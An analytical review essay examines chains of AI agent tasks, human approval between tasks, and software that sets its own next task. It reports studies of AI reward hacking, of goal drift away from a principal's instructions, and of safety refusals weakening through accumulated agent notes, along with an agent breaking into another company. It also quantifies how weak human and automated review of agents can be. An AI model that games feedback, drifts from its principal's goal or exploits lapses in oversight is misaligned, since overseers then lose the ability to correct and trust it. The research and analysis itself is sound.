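Most principals read what an agent produced, comment on it and order another version, rather than training the model. Pan, He and colleagues (2024), in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, tested whether this feedback alone is enough to cause reward hacking. For each of 23 college application essays written by people, one copy of a language model edited the essay and another copy scored it and suggested improvements, for five rounds. Afterwards, 23 paid annotators with a background in the humanities scored the essays using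 the same rubric as the model, and no annotator saw two versions from the same series.

With GPT-3.5, the model judge's scores rose and then levelled off, while the human scores eventually fell. A judge running on the same model but without the conversation history gave scores close to the human ones, so the loop caused the inflation. The gap between the model judge's scores and the human scores was clear when the writer and the judge saw the same number of earlier rounds, and statistically insignificant when they saw different numbers. The gap was smaller with GPT-4, and the human scores for its later essays rose.

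Shared history seems to have made the judge in the essay experiment less reliable, which suggests that whoever judges the quality of the work should do so without that history. But Spera's result implies that an approver needs a record of what earlier tasks left behind. A firm designing an approval step might have to give these jobs to different people.

Writing for an audience is a plainer test of what a principal might want. In another 2024 study, Alexander Pan and co-workers had a model repeatedly rewrite tweets to gain more engagement from simulated readers. According to Jane Pan and colleagues, both engagement and toxicity rose. Nobody had asked for toxic tweets, and each rewrite was a small task with a clear end.

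El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, measured a related effect, although they retrained the models. They had two small open models, Qwen and Llama, write sales pitches, election messages and posts about news stories. GPT-4o-mini played an audience of 20 different people who chose between two versions, and the researchers then trained the models on the winners. After training with the audience's comments as well as its choices, Qwen's posts beat those of the untrained model about 57.5 per cent of the time. The share of its posts containing disinformation, as judged by another model, rose from 1.7 to 4.8 per cent, which the abstract reports as a 188.6 per cent increase.

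Llama's disinformation rate fell instead, from 7.8 to 5.5 per cent, while its posts won about 52.4 per cent of the time. Across both models, both training methods and five measures of harm, 18 of the 20 rates rose, but some rose very little. Qwen's rate of encouraging unsafe behaviour, for example, went from 1.60 to 1.69 per cent with the simpler method. The abstract pairs a 4.9 per cent gain in votes, which is Llama's, with a 22.3 per cent rise in disinformation, which is Qwen's. The results support the claim that training for an audience's favour often brings some dishonesty, even when the instructions call for truthfulness, but not the claim that dishonesty rises in fixed proportion to the favour gained. El and Zou trained each model in a single pass, so the experiment can't show whether the effect would build up over a chain of campaigns.

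More recent work has found reward hacking during use in newer models. *COBALT*, a 2026 paper on training models to write code over several rounds, found considerable reward hacking when the feedback came from faulty tests. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) studied agents that keep a memory of past jobs and how well each one went. The researchers wrote 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, each with a history of actions and ratings followed by a new request. In more than 60 per cent of cases, leading models including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro chose what had scored well before over what served the user or the business. One medical agent, having learned that reassurance earned good ratings, told a patient with a gunshot wound to breathe deeply. Because the researchers wrote the histories by hand, the result shows that misleading records can cause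 this behaviour, but not how often ordinary work would produce such records.

They also let a coding agent work through a standard set of software problems for three rounds and write down what it had learned. In a separate test, the agent refused 99.4 per cent of requests for harmful code before this work and 54.4 per cent with its notes in view. Nobody had retrained it, and the notes came from ordinary programming work. This is one model on one test, but it matters for the idea that agents could replace some of the refusals a principal loses when employees go. A customer's accumulated notes might weaken a refusal the developer built in, without either of them intending this.

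### Holding a goal over a long run

An AI agent can also move away from the goal its owner gave it. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, measured this tendency, called *goal drift*. They made language models portfolio managers in a simulated investment fund and told them either to maximize profit or to minimize the carbon emissions of the companies the fund owned. The models then received news and emails that favoured the opposite goal, but never a direct order to change. The main drift score is the share of its budget that an agent puts into stocks that suit its goal without this pressure, minus the share it puts into them under pressure. If those shares are 80 and 60 per cent, the score is 0.2.

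Under this pressure, and with a plain statement of the goal, scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for the profit goal and from 0.25 to 0.37 for the emissions goal. Telling the agents that this was their "one and only goal" significantly reduced drift for all four models.

In a version of the experiment closer to the question of power, the agents' lasting goal was to cut emissions, but they were instructed to make money first, until the fund reached a set size. The researchers were looking for early signs of *intrinsification*, in which a system comes to treat a useful means, such as money, as an end. Agents drifted further from their lasting goal when the money-making phase was longer. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 steps, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet was almost unaffected after 64 steps and more than 90,000 tokens (the fragments of text that models process). Agents were more likely to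 keep profitable stocks that they should have sold than to buy new ones.

Most drift disappeared when the researchers replaced the money-making phase with one equally long message of filler, so distance from the original instructions was not the main problem. When they replaced the agent's earlier replies with random text, drift rose with the number of such replies, which suggests that the models drifted because they were copying the pattern of their own past behaviour. Most of the supporting correlations were not statistically significant, and the researchers call the evidence suggestive.

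If habit is the cause, dividing work into bounded tasks could help the principal, because an agent that starts each job with a fresh statement of her wishes has no past behaviour to imitate. A chain of short jobs might then pursue her open-ended aim more faithfully than one agent running for months.

That depends on what each agent receives from the one before. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the trading experiment with models from 2025 and the older GPT-4o mini. Over 30 steps under pressure, only GPT-4o mini departed from the goal by more than minor fluctuations. Each newer model then took over a run in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted, with the full record in view. Several adopted the drift, and some, such as Claude Sonnet 4.5 with extended reasoning, appeared to recognize the right goal but struggled to pursue it. Only GPT-5.1 resisted consistently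 across the tests.

In the hardest test, GPT-4o mini spent 32 steps on a temporary emissions goal and was then due to return to seeking profit. A newer model took over ten steps after that. Most of the newer models put new money into profitable stocks but failed to sell the environmental ones they had inherited. The results of one task can outlast its purpose simply because the next agent doesn't undo them.

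Menon and colleagues found much less inheritance in a simulated hospital emergency room, where the agents had to place insured patients ahead of uninsured ones. Messages and patient deaths pushed them to prioritize by medical need instead. Most models went back to following their instructions after taking over, possibly because sorting a queue is simpler than managing a portfolio. An agent that drifted would have treated the sickest patients first, so other people should not always want agents to stay faithful to the principal. The researchers also point out that agents that hold firmly to a goal could be more dangerous if the goal is bad, since drift currently limits how long a model can keep up a deception.

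### A hundred handovers

Suppose, for illustration, that each handover between the delivery company's agents preserves the owner's intention 99 per cent of the time, and that failures are independent. The chance that the intention survives 100 handovers intact is then 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. On these assumptions, long chains would be a poor way to pursue a long-range aim, and there would be less reason to worry about them.

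Real long runs don't follow the curve. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long-running agents, describes Vending-Bench, a test in which an agent runs a simulated vending-machine business over more than 20 million tokens. Capable models make a profit in most runs, but every model sometimes falls into a loop of mistakes from which it rarely recovers. These breakdowns aren't clearly linked to how full the model's working memory is. A principal with many chains might therefore find that most do well and a few fail completely. She could drop the failures and continue with the rest, which is also a kind of selection.

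The 37 per cent is also the chance that nothing ever went wrong, but a chain can go wrong and recover. If the owner has a one-in-five chance of noticing and repairing a departure at each handover, the chain is off course about 5 per cent of the time in the long run. With a one-in-fifty chance, it is off course about a third of the time. So the loss per handover matters less than how often somebody corrects it.

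None of these experiments measured that rate of correction, because none had a real human principal review the work between tasks. In MONA, a model or a calculated score gave the approval. In population-based training, a fixed rule copied the best fifth. The essay annotators gave their scores after the loop had finished, and in *Moloch's Bargain* people compared the sales pitches only after training. In the trading simulation, a language model had written the angry investors' messages in advance. A real owner might have asked why the fund still held the wrong stocks, or might have been too busy to check.

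## Measurements of human approval between tasks

Whether an owner has time to check her agents' work depends partly on how many agents she runs and how long each task and review takes. In a hypothetical case, a reviewer takes six minutes to read what an agent has delivered and approve its next task, so she can review ten tasks an hour. If each task keeps an agent busy for an hour, she can supervise eleven agents, since ten are working while she reviews the eleventh. Adding a twelfth would make agents wait longer for review without getting more tasks done.

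One reviewer can keep 1 + *L*/*m* agents busy, where *L* is the length of a task and *m* is the time needed to review it. If tasks grow from one hour to sixteen and review still takes six minutes, that number rises from 11 to 161. The reviewer still approves ten tasks an hour, but each minute of review now covers 160 minutes of agents' work instead of ten.

If her reviews grew in step with the tasks, to 96 minutes each, she could still manage only eleven agents. So approval limits how much a chain gets done only if people spend longer reviewing larger tasks. Otherwise, an owner who loses rounds to slow approval, as in the four-round example, can order more work in each round to make up for it.

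Agents also need help while they work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), an account of how the company's researchers use coding agents, looked at tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Over half of the successful ones involved at least one human intervention. This figure covers only tasks that succeeded, so we can't tell from it how many would have failed without help. If half of the sixteen-hour tasks in the example needed half an hour of help, the average task would take 21 minutes of the reviewer's time, and she could keep about 46 agents busy instead of 161. The ratio at OpenAI was far lower. By mid-August 2026, agents worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human labor, up from less than one before June.

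### When output outgrew review

Programming has the best records of approval because developers usually submit each piece of work as a *pull request*, a proposed change that a colleague can review before it joins the shared code. Later tasks build on the approved changes, so the reviewer helps decide what code the next task starts from.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) is a study of a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that engineers should double their output within a year by using AI. Its data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The company reached its target after ten months, by which time it attributed about 90 per cent of pull requests to AI.

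| Measure | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer each month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a human reviewer's written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Share with an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The company's number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold while its number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer handled about twice as many. The typical reviewer still commented on about three a month, but approved roughly twice as many without comment. Multiplying the figures suggests that people reviewed more than twice as many changes as before, while the number no human reviewed grew about ninefold.

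Human review slowed individual changes. He and colleagues compared changes by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size, and found that AI-written changes took about 20 per cent longer to go from first human review to acceptance. The delay limited total output only briefly, because the company then relied less on human approval, sending more of its work through automated review and, late in the period, automatic approval.

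This caused the company no obvious problems. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, and authors were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, though they warn that such measures miss security incidents and code that slowly becomes hard to maintain. The measures would also miss anything the company did not regard as a fault, such as a change that worked but collected more data about customers than they expected.

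The company had unlimited budgets for AI tools and a public target, so others may not go as far. He and colleagues also attribute only part of the doubling to AI, cautiously estimating its effect at about 1.5 times. Review is also incomplete elsewhere. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers the code repositories of 224 organizations that work on AI. Another person formally reviewed about 80 per cent of the pull requests without signs of AI. The rate was typically 8.1 percentage points lower for those with signs of AI, but the gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the results by contributor, which suggests that it came mainly from a few people who submit many changes.

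For contributors whom the paper calls "fleet operators", the rate fell below 30 per cent, from only about 50 per cent at the start of 2024, before agents were in use. In repositories that stayed active throughout, it fell to a median of 40 per cent. Some of these people were therefore already working with little review, and agents let them do more work that way.

In the survey and interviews of *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 79 per cent of developers had used AI to understand a pull request or guide their review. The interviews suggest that developers turn to AI because they already have too much to review, but the results do not support the idea that using AI to review the work of AI removes this problem. A quarter of respondents used AI to decide which changes deserved their attention. This is sensible for a busy reviewer, but a harmful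 change that the software ranks as routine may then get no human review.

### Work that costs more to check than to do

A firm may have good commercial reasons to use work that it can't check. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, explain why by comparing two costs for each task. The cost of having a machine do it is

*c*ₐ = *H* / [ *K* · (*A* + *P*) ]

*H* measures how many hard-to-measure things a good answer depends on, *K* is computing power, *A* is public knowledge and *P* is the firm's own data. The cost of checking the result is

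*c*ᵥ = *w* · *t* / *S*

Here *t* is how long it takes before the outcome shows whether the work was good, *S* is the checker's experience and *w* is the cost of her time. Computing power lowers the cost of automation, *c*ₐ, but does not appear in the formula for the cost of checking, *c*ᵥ. Catalini and colleagues expect firms to automate a task when *c*ₐ is below a human's wage, and to be able to afford checking it when *c*ᵥ is below a budget *B*, the most that safety on that task is worth to them. They call the tasks that are cheap to automate but too expensive to check the "Runaway Risk Zone".

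In the delivery company, the owner knows by the next evening whether an agent filled the vans well. If an agent recommends a ten-year lease on a depot, she may not know for years whether the advice was good. An experienced property manager can judge the lease sooner, but if he has twice the experience and costs three times as much, checking becomes 50% more expensive. The model implies that checking costs most when results come late, as they do for many of the tasks that enlarge a company. If Catalini and colleagues are right, approval will be weakest on the tasks with the largest continuation value.

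They argue that leaving work unchecked can still be rational for a firm, because it keeps the savings while others bear much of the accumulated risk. Their remedies include liability rules that make firms pay for the damage and public investment in ways to check the work.

The model's assumption about unchecked work is harsher than the evidence warrants. Catalini and colleagues assume that such work adds nothing to real output and uses up resources, but the company that He and colleagues studied merged far more unreviewed code without a visible rise in failures. People also don't always need to wait for an outcome to judge work. For example, a surveyor can compare the depot's rent with others in the town before anyone signs the lease.

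Their headline measure, the *measurability gap*, is the share of tasks that machines can do cheaply minus the share that people can afford to check. It can also miss the problem it was designed to show, because the two shares may cover different tasks. Suppose machines can cheaply do 50 tasks out of 100, people can afford to check 50, and only 30 are on both lists. The gap is zero, although machines can cheaply do 20 tasks that people can't afford to check. An auditor would need to count those 20 directly.

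### What people approve and what they refuse

The most detailed records of people supervising agents come from Claude Code, a programming agent made by the AI company Anthropic. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses data from late 2025 and early 2026, when Claude Code asked for approval of each action unless the user chose otherwise. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without manual approval in about 20 per cent of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40 per cent.

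Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9 per cent of *turns* (the stretches of work between a user's message and the agent's next stop), compared with 5 per cent for people with around ten sessions. Anthropic attributes this to people moving from approving every step to watching and intervening when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but people who keep using a product for 750 sessions may differ from those who give up early.

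In Anthropic's data on agents that other firms had built with its models, people had some involvement in 87 per cent of actions on the simplest tasks but 67 per cent on the most complex. Anthropic judged only 0.8 per cent of actions to be irreversible. But software rated each action separately, and Anthropic says it could not reconstruct how those actions combined into longer sequences. A business owner, for example, could cancel any one of twenty supply contracts but find it very hard to withdraw from all of them once a rival supplier has closed.

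*SWE-chat* (2026), a study of real coding sessions collected outside Anthropic, found that users interrupted Claude Code in 3.5 to 5.2 per cent of turns. They corrected it after it finished a turn more often than they interrupted it. Even users who left all the code-writing to the agent pushed back at a substantial rate, so users who leave an agent alone while it works don't necessarily accept what it delivers.

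How much people push back also depends on what they have to approve. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users accepted 97 per cent of requests to take a single action but rejected 39 per cent of the agent's plans. Approving a plan is closer to re-authorization, because the user decides what the agent will do next. The difference fits Drexler's prediction that people will keep strategic choices and delegate tactical ones. However, some rejections may have been requests to change a detail, and all of these users were working on software, where plans are quick to read.

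An acceptance rate of 97 per cent doesn't show that people are careless, because most of the requests were probably safe. If one request in a thousand were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would accept 99.9 per cent of requests, and so would a reviewer who refused one in a thousand at random. To find out whether approvers can tell dangerous requests from safe ones, someone has to plant a request that they ought to refuse.

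Anthropic studied how 1,053 paid testers responded to permission requests during a coding task in an artificial environment. The testers did not know what the study measured. Partway through, the text of one request changed to a clearly dangerous command, which only 143 testers (13.6 per cent) refused. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automated check blocked 89 per cent of the same commands, including 800 that testers had approved. Testers refused only six that the check had allowed.

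Anthropic published these results to support its decision to make the automated check the default. The testers had no files at stake, and a developer might check more carefully before approving a command that could delete a month's work. The decline during a session is more informative, since it compares people working under the same conditions, and one would expect it from anyone who had just approved fifty harmless commands. Catalini and colleagues warn that using AI to verify AI creates false confidence because the systems share blind spots. The planted commands don't test for this, because they were dangerous in ways that both software and a careful person could recognise.

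The example of a hundred handovers, each with a 1 per cent chance of losing the owner's intention, left out the rate at which owners correct a loss, and the experiment gives a rough value for it. If owners notice a loss as often as the testers refused the dangerous command, 13.6 per cent of the time, the chain is off course about 7 per cent of the time in the long run. At the 5 per cent rate for tired testers, it is off course about 17 per cent of the time. A lost intention may be harder to spot than a dangerous command, but even a poor approver keeps the chain mostly on course if she gets many chances to correct it.

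### Following the agent's suggestion

Approvers may also take their opinions from the agent they are supervising. In Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026), 50 professional analysts carried out a realistic statistical analysis with Claude Code. The researchers picked at random which option the agent would favour, and the analysts chose it 86 per cent of the time. Without random assignment, the agent and the analysts might have agreed only because both had recognised the best answer.

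The analysts may not have made mistakes, since such questions often have more than one reasonable answer. That also makes the influence harder to detect. If the delivery company's agent leans slightly towards buying when buying and renting look equally good, the owner can approve fifty defensible purchases and end up with far more property than she would have chosen herself, even though she formally made every decision. The study was small and Anthropic ran it on its own product, but the result gives little support to the idea that experts stay in charge.

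In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 such policies and found that people are largely unable to perform the oversight expected of them. The policies also give faulty systems a legitimacy they have not earned, because a human appears to be responsible.

Green wanted agencies, before adopting an algorithm, to justify using one for the decision at all and to give evidence that their planned oversight works. The public would then review the justification. A firm could apply the same test to its approval steps by planting requests that a good approver should refuse. A firm that relied on staff to click through permission requests would fail if they did as badly as the 1,053 testers.

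### Faults in the aim itself

Even an approver who never tired and never deferred to an agent would judge each task by what she wants, so her review would catch departures from her aim but not faults in the aim itself. If an agent misreads "expand the business" and prepares a bid for a taxi firm, the owner refuses, because taxis are no use to her. If the next agent proposes renting every loading bay near the market so that no rival can park there, she may see exactly what the plan would do and approve it for that reason.

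Approval may even help a chain of tasks pursue an open-ended aim, because a conscientious approver consistently chooses tasks that serve it. Without her, errors at the handovers would eventually scatter the agents' efforts, but she can keep them working toward the aim for as long as she holds it. The operators of a 2025 espionage campaign that used Claude approved key steps themselves, which did not protect the organizations they were attacking.

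For Anthropic's study of autonomy, Claude sorted 500,000 interruptions by their likely cause. The most common was to supply missing technical context or a correction, at 32 per cent, while only 5 per cent were to change requirements in the middle of a task. These causes are Claude's guesses, and people may change their requirements more often between tasks, but most of this supervision seems to help agents do what the user already wanted.

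When an approver refuses a task, the resources meant for it can also go to other work. On 7 August 2026, after early evidence that its Astra model might have dangerous hacking abilities, OpenAI restricted work with it to more secure environments. Over the following week, in the training work OpenAI analysed, the computing power allocated to models of Astra's class fell by a further 59.2 per cent. The allocation to other models rose by 17.2 per cent, offsetting about 85 per cent of the fall. The restriction may still have achieved its purpose, since the risk came from a particular model, but an approver who refuses one route to expansion should expect the resources to move to another.

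An approver other than the owner, such as a bank or a council, can refuse something she wants, and so can correct the direction of the chain as well as its errors. A council deciding on a parking permit might care a great deal about the market traders. But a bank deciding whether to finance the second depot cares only whether the owner repays, not whether she dominates the town, so it would finance a monopoly that made its loan safer. The approver's aim therefore has to conflict with the principal's where the harm would occur, not just differ from it.

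Outside approvers also need enough information and the freedom to refuse. A council that receives twenty permit applications from companies with different names may not realise that the companies have the same owner. Colleagues may not meet these conditions. The reviewers in the study by He and colleagues worked for the company that had set the target of doubling output, so each refusal worked against their employer's announced goal. They could object to bad code more easily than to the purpose of the product.

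### The value of a pause

One can reply that even an approver who agrees with everything is useful, because the work stops while she decides. In that time she may change her mind or new information may arrive. Suppose (with invented figures) that the ten-year lease is worth 100 to the owner if she wins the hospital contract and −80 if she doesn't, and that her chances are even. Signing today is worth 10 on average. If waiting a month costs 5 and she will know by then who has won, waiting is worth 45 on average, even if nobody disagrees with her, because she signs only if she wins the contract.

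The gain from waiting depends on the lease being hard to undo. If she could cancel it for a small fee, she might as well sign now. The gain also depends on news arriving during the pause, and most pauses in the data are too short for that. The median turn in Claude Code lasted about 45 seconds, so a user who approves the next step at once has many chances to reconsider but hardly any time to learn anything new. A week's delay before an irreversible step would probably do more good than a hundred quick confirmations.

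A pause can also change the conditions under which work resumes. After agents from one of its evaluations broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI stopped part of its training for two weeks. It used the time to strengthen the environments in which its agents work and extend its monitoring, and it says it now requires more evidence of good behavior throughout training. Some workloads restarted under the new controls while others remained paused, so OpenAI did reconsider its work, but only after serious harm to another company.

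Time between tasks also gives outsiders a chance to act. A 1976 American law requires firms planning a large merger to notify the government and usually wait 30 days, during which the authorities can investigate or go to court. The firms have already approved the merger, and the delay is for people who may not share their aim. A delivery company that had to publish its plans to buy depots would give its rivals and the council a similar chance.

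An owner with time to think may become more ambitious, and a rival might buy the depot first. Delay also hurts a company that is building capacity far more than one that only sells, so the principals with the most to gain from accumulating power have the strongest reason to shorten the pause. A firm that sets its own approval rules can do so at any time, as the software company did. A waiting period that binds every competitor weakens the reason to shorten the pause, because waiting no longer puts an owner behind.

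## Systems in which software chooses the next task

A firm that wants no pause between tasks has to let software choose the next one. It can hand over the choice gradually, and the delivery company might use different arrangements for different kinds of work.

| Arrangement | How the next task starts | Who can stop the chain | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written requests | The owner writes it | The owner, by writing nothing | The chain ends with the current task |
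| Suggestions | The owner picks from a list that software drew up | The owner, by picking nothing | The chain ends and suggestions pile up |
| Batch approval | Software proposes a set of tasks and a manager approves them together | The manager, by refusing the set or cancelling the rest of it | The chain ends when the set runs out |
| Timers and rules | A clock or an event starts a task that somebody defined earlier | Anyone who can delete the rule | The same task keeps recurring |
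| Standing objective | Software writes the task, approves it and judges the result | Anyone who can withdraw the objective, the money or the machines | New tasks keep coming |

An owner who picks from the software's suggestions makes the final choice, but only among the options listed. If the software offers her three depots to rent, she may never ask whether to rent one at all. A manager who approves a batch of forty tasks on Monday makes a single decision, and some of the tasks may no longer make sense by Thursday.

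Even a rule that takes no intelligence to apply, such as "bid for every contract within twenty miles", could double a company's size while its owner is away. Under a standing objective, the software also decides what kind of task comes next, so a search for customers can lead to a search for depots and then to a bid to buy a rival.

### What happens when nobody acts

The owner can stop the work under any of these arrangements. They differ more in what happens when she does nothing. Suppose she falls ill for thirty days and each task takes a day. If she writes or picks every task, the agents finish the current one and wait. If a manager approved five tasks before she fell ill and nobody approves more, work stops within a week. If the software chooses each task to serve a standing objective, she comes back to thirty finished tasks, each building on the one before.

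A system that needs human approval for its next task stops when nobody is paying attention, while a system that doesn't need approval keeps running. Companies that sell subscriptions profit from the same change in default when they renew contracts unless the customer cancels.

More bad tasks get through when tasks start unless the owner objects than when each one needs her approval. Suppose she reviews a share *q* of proposed tasks and recognizes a bad one with probability *d*. A bad task goes ahead with probability *q*(1 − *d*) if her approval is required, and 1 − *qd* if tasks start unless she objects. With *q* at 20 per cent and *d* at 90 per cent, the probabilities are 2 per cent and 82 per cent. But requiring approval also holds up the 80 per cent of good tasks she doesn't review, which is why a busy firm is tempted to let tasks start by default.

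An Anthropic study of its own staff indicates the size of that temptation. According to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*, agents there spent around 80 per cent of their session time waiting for human input. Removing every wait would allow up to five times as much work in the same sessions. The true gain would be smaller, because some sessions were probably open while their users slept or sat in meetings.

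People who doubt an expansion also lose some of their power to delay it. When people must approve the lease on a second depot, the delivery company's accountant can hold it up by continuing to argue that the depot is a mistake. Software with a standing objective may sign the lease before the argument is settled.

### Early loops and scheduled wake-ups

Programs that write their own next task became popular in the spring of 2023. BabyAGI, by the venture investor Yohei Nakajima, was a short script that repeatedly prompted a language model to carry out the first task on a list, then to write new tasks based on the result, and then to reorder the list. Its sample objective was to solve world hunger, and the script had no test for whether it had met the objective.

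AutoGPT, which the game developer Toran Bruce Richards released at about the same time, normally proposed a command and waited for the user to approve it. The user could also approve a chosen number of commands in advance, or start a "continuous mode" that ran without approval. The documentation warned that this mode might run forever. Neither project produced much careful measurement. Users reported that the software repeated searches, lost track of its task and ran up bills, which suggests that the loop was easy to build but the model inside it was too weak to make much progress.

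Since then, models have changed more than loops have. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cites an estimate by METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, that Claude Mythos Preview could work on long tasks for at least 16 hours.

OpenClaw, an open-source assistant by the programmer Peter Steinberger that spread quickly in early 2026, wakes every half hour by default, reads a checklist the user keeps in a file, and either acts or reports that nothing needs attention. The standard instructions tell the model not to revive old tasks from earlier conversations, so the list limits what it can start when it wakes. The user can also ask the agent to edit the list, in which case the software writes part of its own schedule. Moltbook, a social network for such agents, invited them to add an entry that fetched new instructions from its website every few hours. Whoever controlled the site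 could then have set tasks for agents on other people's machines. The evidence about OpenClaw, too, is mostly anecdotal.

### A shop with a software manager

In a better-documented trial in 2025, Anthropic and the testing company Andon Labs put a Claude model in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. *Project Vend*, by the programmer Simon Willison, reproduces part of the model's instructions, including an order to "generate profits" from a vending machine and a warning that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. The agent thus had a standing objective and a budget, and it chose what to stock and what to charge. It lost money in its first phase.

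Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes the second phase of an experiment in which an AI agent ran a shop. This phase introduced newer models, better tools and a manager agent, which set targets such as selling 100 items in a week and required the shopkeeper to report back. Weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared, and the business grew to three cities.

The manager probably deserves little of the credit. Discounts fell by about 80 per cent and giveaways by half after it arrived, but it tripled refunds and doubled store credits, which also cost the shop money. It refused more than a hundred requests for lenient treatment of customers but approved about eight times as many. Anthropic thinks the shop may have made money in spite of the manager. The shopkeeper and the manager ran on the same underlying model and had many of the same blind spots. Ngo expected firms to drop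 their human chief executives once software did the job better, and in this shop the software executive was the weak part. Anthropic gives more credit to a rule requiring the shopkeeper to check prices and delivery times before answering a customer, although it changed so much at once that nobody can separate the effects.

The trial also shows both defaults in one business. Anthropic did not give the agents access to the payment system, so no stock arrived unless a human responded. But the agents could talk to each other without approval, and staff sometimes woke to find that the two had been exchanging messages all night about "eternal transcendence". In one of these exchanges the manager announced that the business had gone from nothing to $527 in under 13 hours. In this case, running without supervision did not lead to gathering power and mostly wasted computing.

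A human caught the most serious business error. An engineer proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, and both agents were ready to sign until another employee pointed out that a 1958 American law bans trading in onion futures. The shop's largest expansion was also a human choice. Anthropic had the shopkeeper open in New York and London because employees there felt left out. The manager once ended a list of targets with "Build the empire", but nothing in the report suggests that it ever planned a new branch.

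### Planners, workers and a judge

Cursor, which makes programming tools, removed people from between the tasks much more thoroughly. Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* describes experiments from around January 2026 with hundreds of agents on one project. At first the agents had equal status and claimed tasks through a shared file. They held their claims too long, and twenty agents did about as much work as two or three. Without a hierarchy, they also avoided hard problems and made small, safe changes.

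The team then divided the work among three roles. *Planners* read the code, create tasks and can start more planners for parts of the project. *Workers* each complete and hand in one task without considering the whole project. After each cycle, a *judge* decides whether to continue, and any new cycle starts fresh. Lin reports that the system still needs these restarts. A planner that starts without an old record to copy avoids the inherited drift seen in the trading experiments.

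The team told this system to build a web browser from scratch. It ran for close to a week and wrote more than a million lines of code. Goldman (2026), in *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI*, reports that no human intervened during the run and that Michael Truell, Cursor's chief executive, wrote that the result "kind of works". Another run spent over three weeks moving Cursor's own code from one programming framework to another. The result passed early automated checks but still needed careful review.

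Cursor's browser run is good evidence that bounded tasks can combine, because no worker had the job of building a browser. It is weaker evidence that they achieve as much together as one far-sighted planner would, since Cursor did not compare them with such a planner and was describing its own product research. Before the run began, people also chose the goal, matched models to roles and rewrote the agents' instructions many times. Lin says those instructions mattered more than the models or the surrounding software.

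Cursor improved its system partly by removing an *integrator* agent, which had been responsible for quality and for settling conflicts between workers, because it created more bottlenecks than it solved. Software approval can therefore slow a chain as human approval does, and a firm in a hurry has the same reason to drop it. The Decoder reports that Cursor's earlier browser swarm made about 1,000 changes an hour and a newer one reached 1,000 a second. At the newer rate, a human reviewer who took six minutes for each change could look at about one in 360,000.

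### Budgets, expiry dates and stopping tests

An owner who gives software a standing objective but wants it to stop eventually has to build in a stopping point. The simplest is a budget. If each task costs $10 and the software has $1,000 to spend, it stops after 100 tasks, even if no one is watching.

A budget limits a chain of tasks only if the chain can't refill it. The shop in Project Vend could spend what it earned, so only losses could bankrupt it. Suppose software starts with $100, and each task has a 55 per cent chance of gaining $10 and a 45 per cent chance of losing $10. The chance that it ever runs out of money is (0.45/0.55)¹⁰, or about 13 per cent. With even odds or worse, it eventually runs out. A refillable budget therefore stops the chains that lose money and lets the ones that accumulate it continue, although the latter are the greater concern for power-seeking. A limit on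 total spending, with earnings going to an account the software can't use, avoids this problem. But that limit covers only money, and a customer list or a password may cost almost nothing to collect.

An expiry date ends the authority to start tasks unless someone renews it, which restores the old default. Railways have long used the same idea in the dead man's handle or pedal, which applies the brakes when the driver releases it. But something other than an attentive person may hold it down. In 2003 a train driver near Waterfall, south of Sydney, had a heart attack, and the weight of his legs kept the pedal pressed. The train derailed and seven people died. An owner whose calendar program renews her agents' authority every month disables her safeguard in much the same way. Most operators have software renew their web certificates, which prove that a site is genuine and often last 90 days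 or less. That suits certificates, but the expiry date on an agent's authority is meant to make a person decide whether to renew it.

Even a sincere expiry date does less to limit expansion if renewal is likely. In the four-round example, an agent with a capacity of 27 sold in the last round and earned 270, because nothing came afterwards. If the owner instead adds one more round with probability *ρ*, selling in both rounds earns an expected 270 + 270*ρ*, while expanding to 81 and then selling earns an expected 810*ρ*. Expanding is better whenever *ρ* is above one half. So an owner who usually renews gives software that values later rounds a reason to keep expanding, even in what should be its last month.

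The remaining way is a *stopping test*, in which someone or something checks after each cycle whether the objective has been met. Willison (2026), in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, describes Cursor's judge as checking whether the project is complete. Lin reports that agents occasionally run "for far too long", while Claude Opus 4.5 tended to stop early and take shortcuts.

A project to build a browser reaches a point at which a reasonable judge would call it done, but a project to "expand the business" never does. A model that judges after each cycle whether the work is complete should therefore always answer no, and the chain stops only when the model makes a mistake. If it wrongly declares the work finished in 2 per cent of cycles, the chain lasts 50 cycles on average, and if a better model cuts that to 0.1 per cent, the chain lasts 1,000. An owner who wants a working stopping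 test has to replace the open-ended aim with one that can be met, such as opening three depots by December.

### AI research as a chain of tasks

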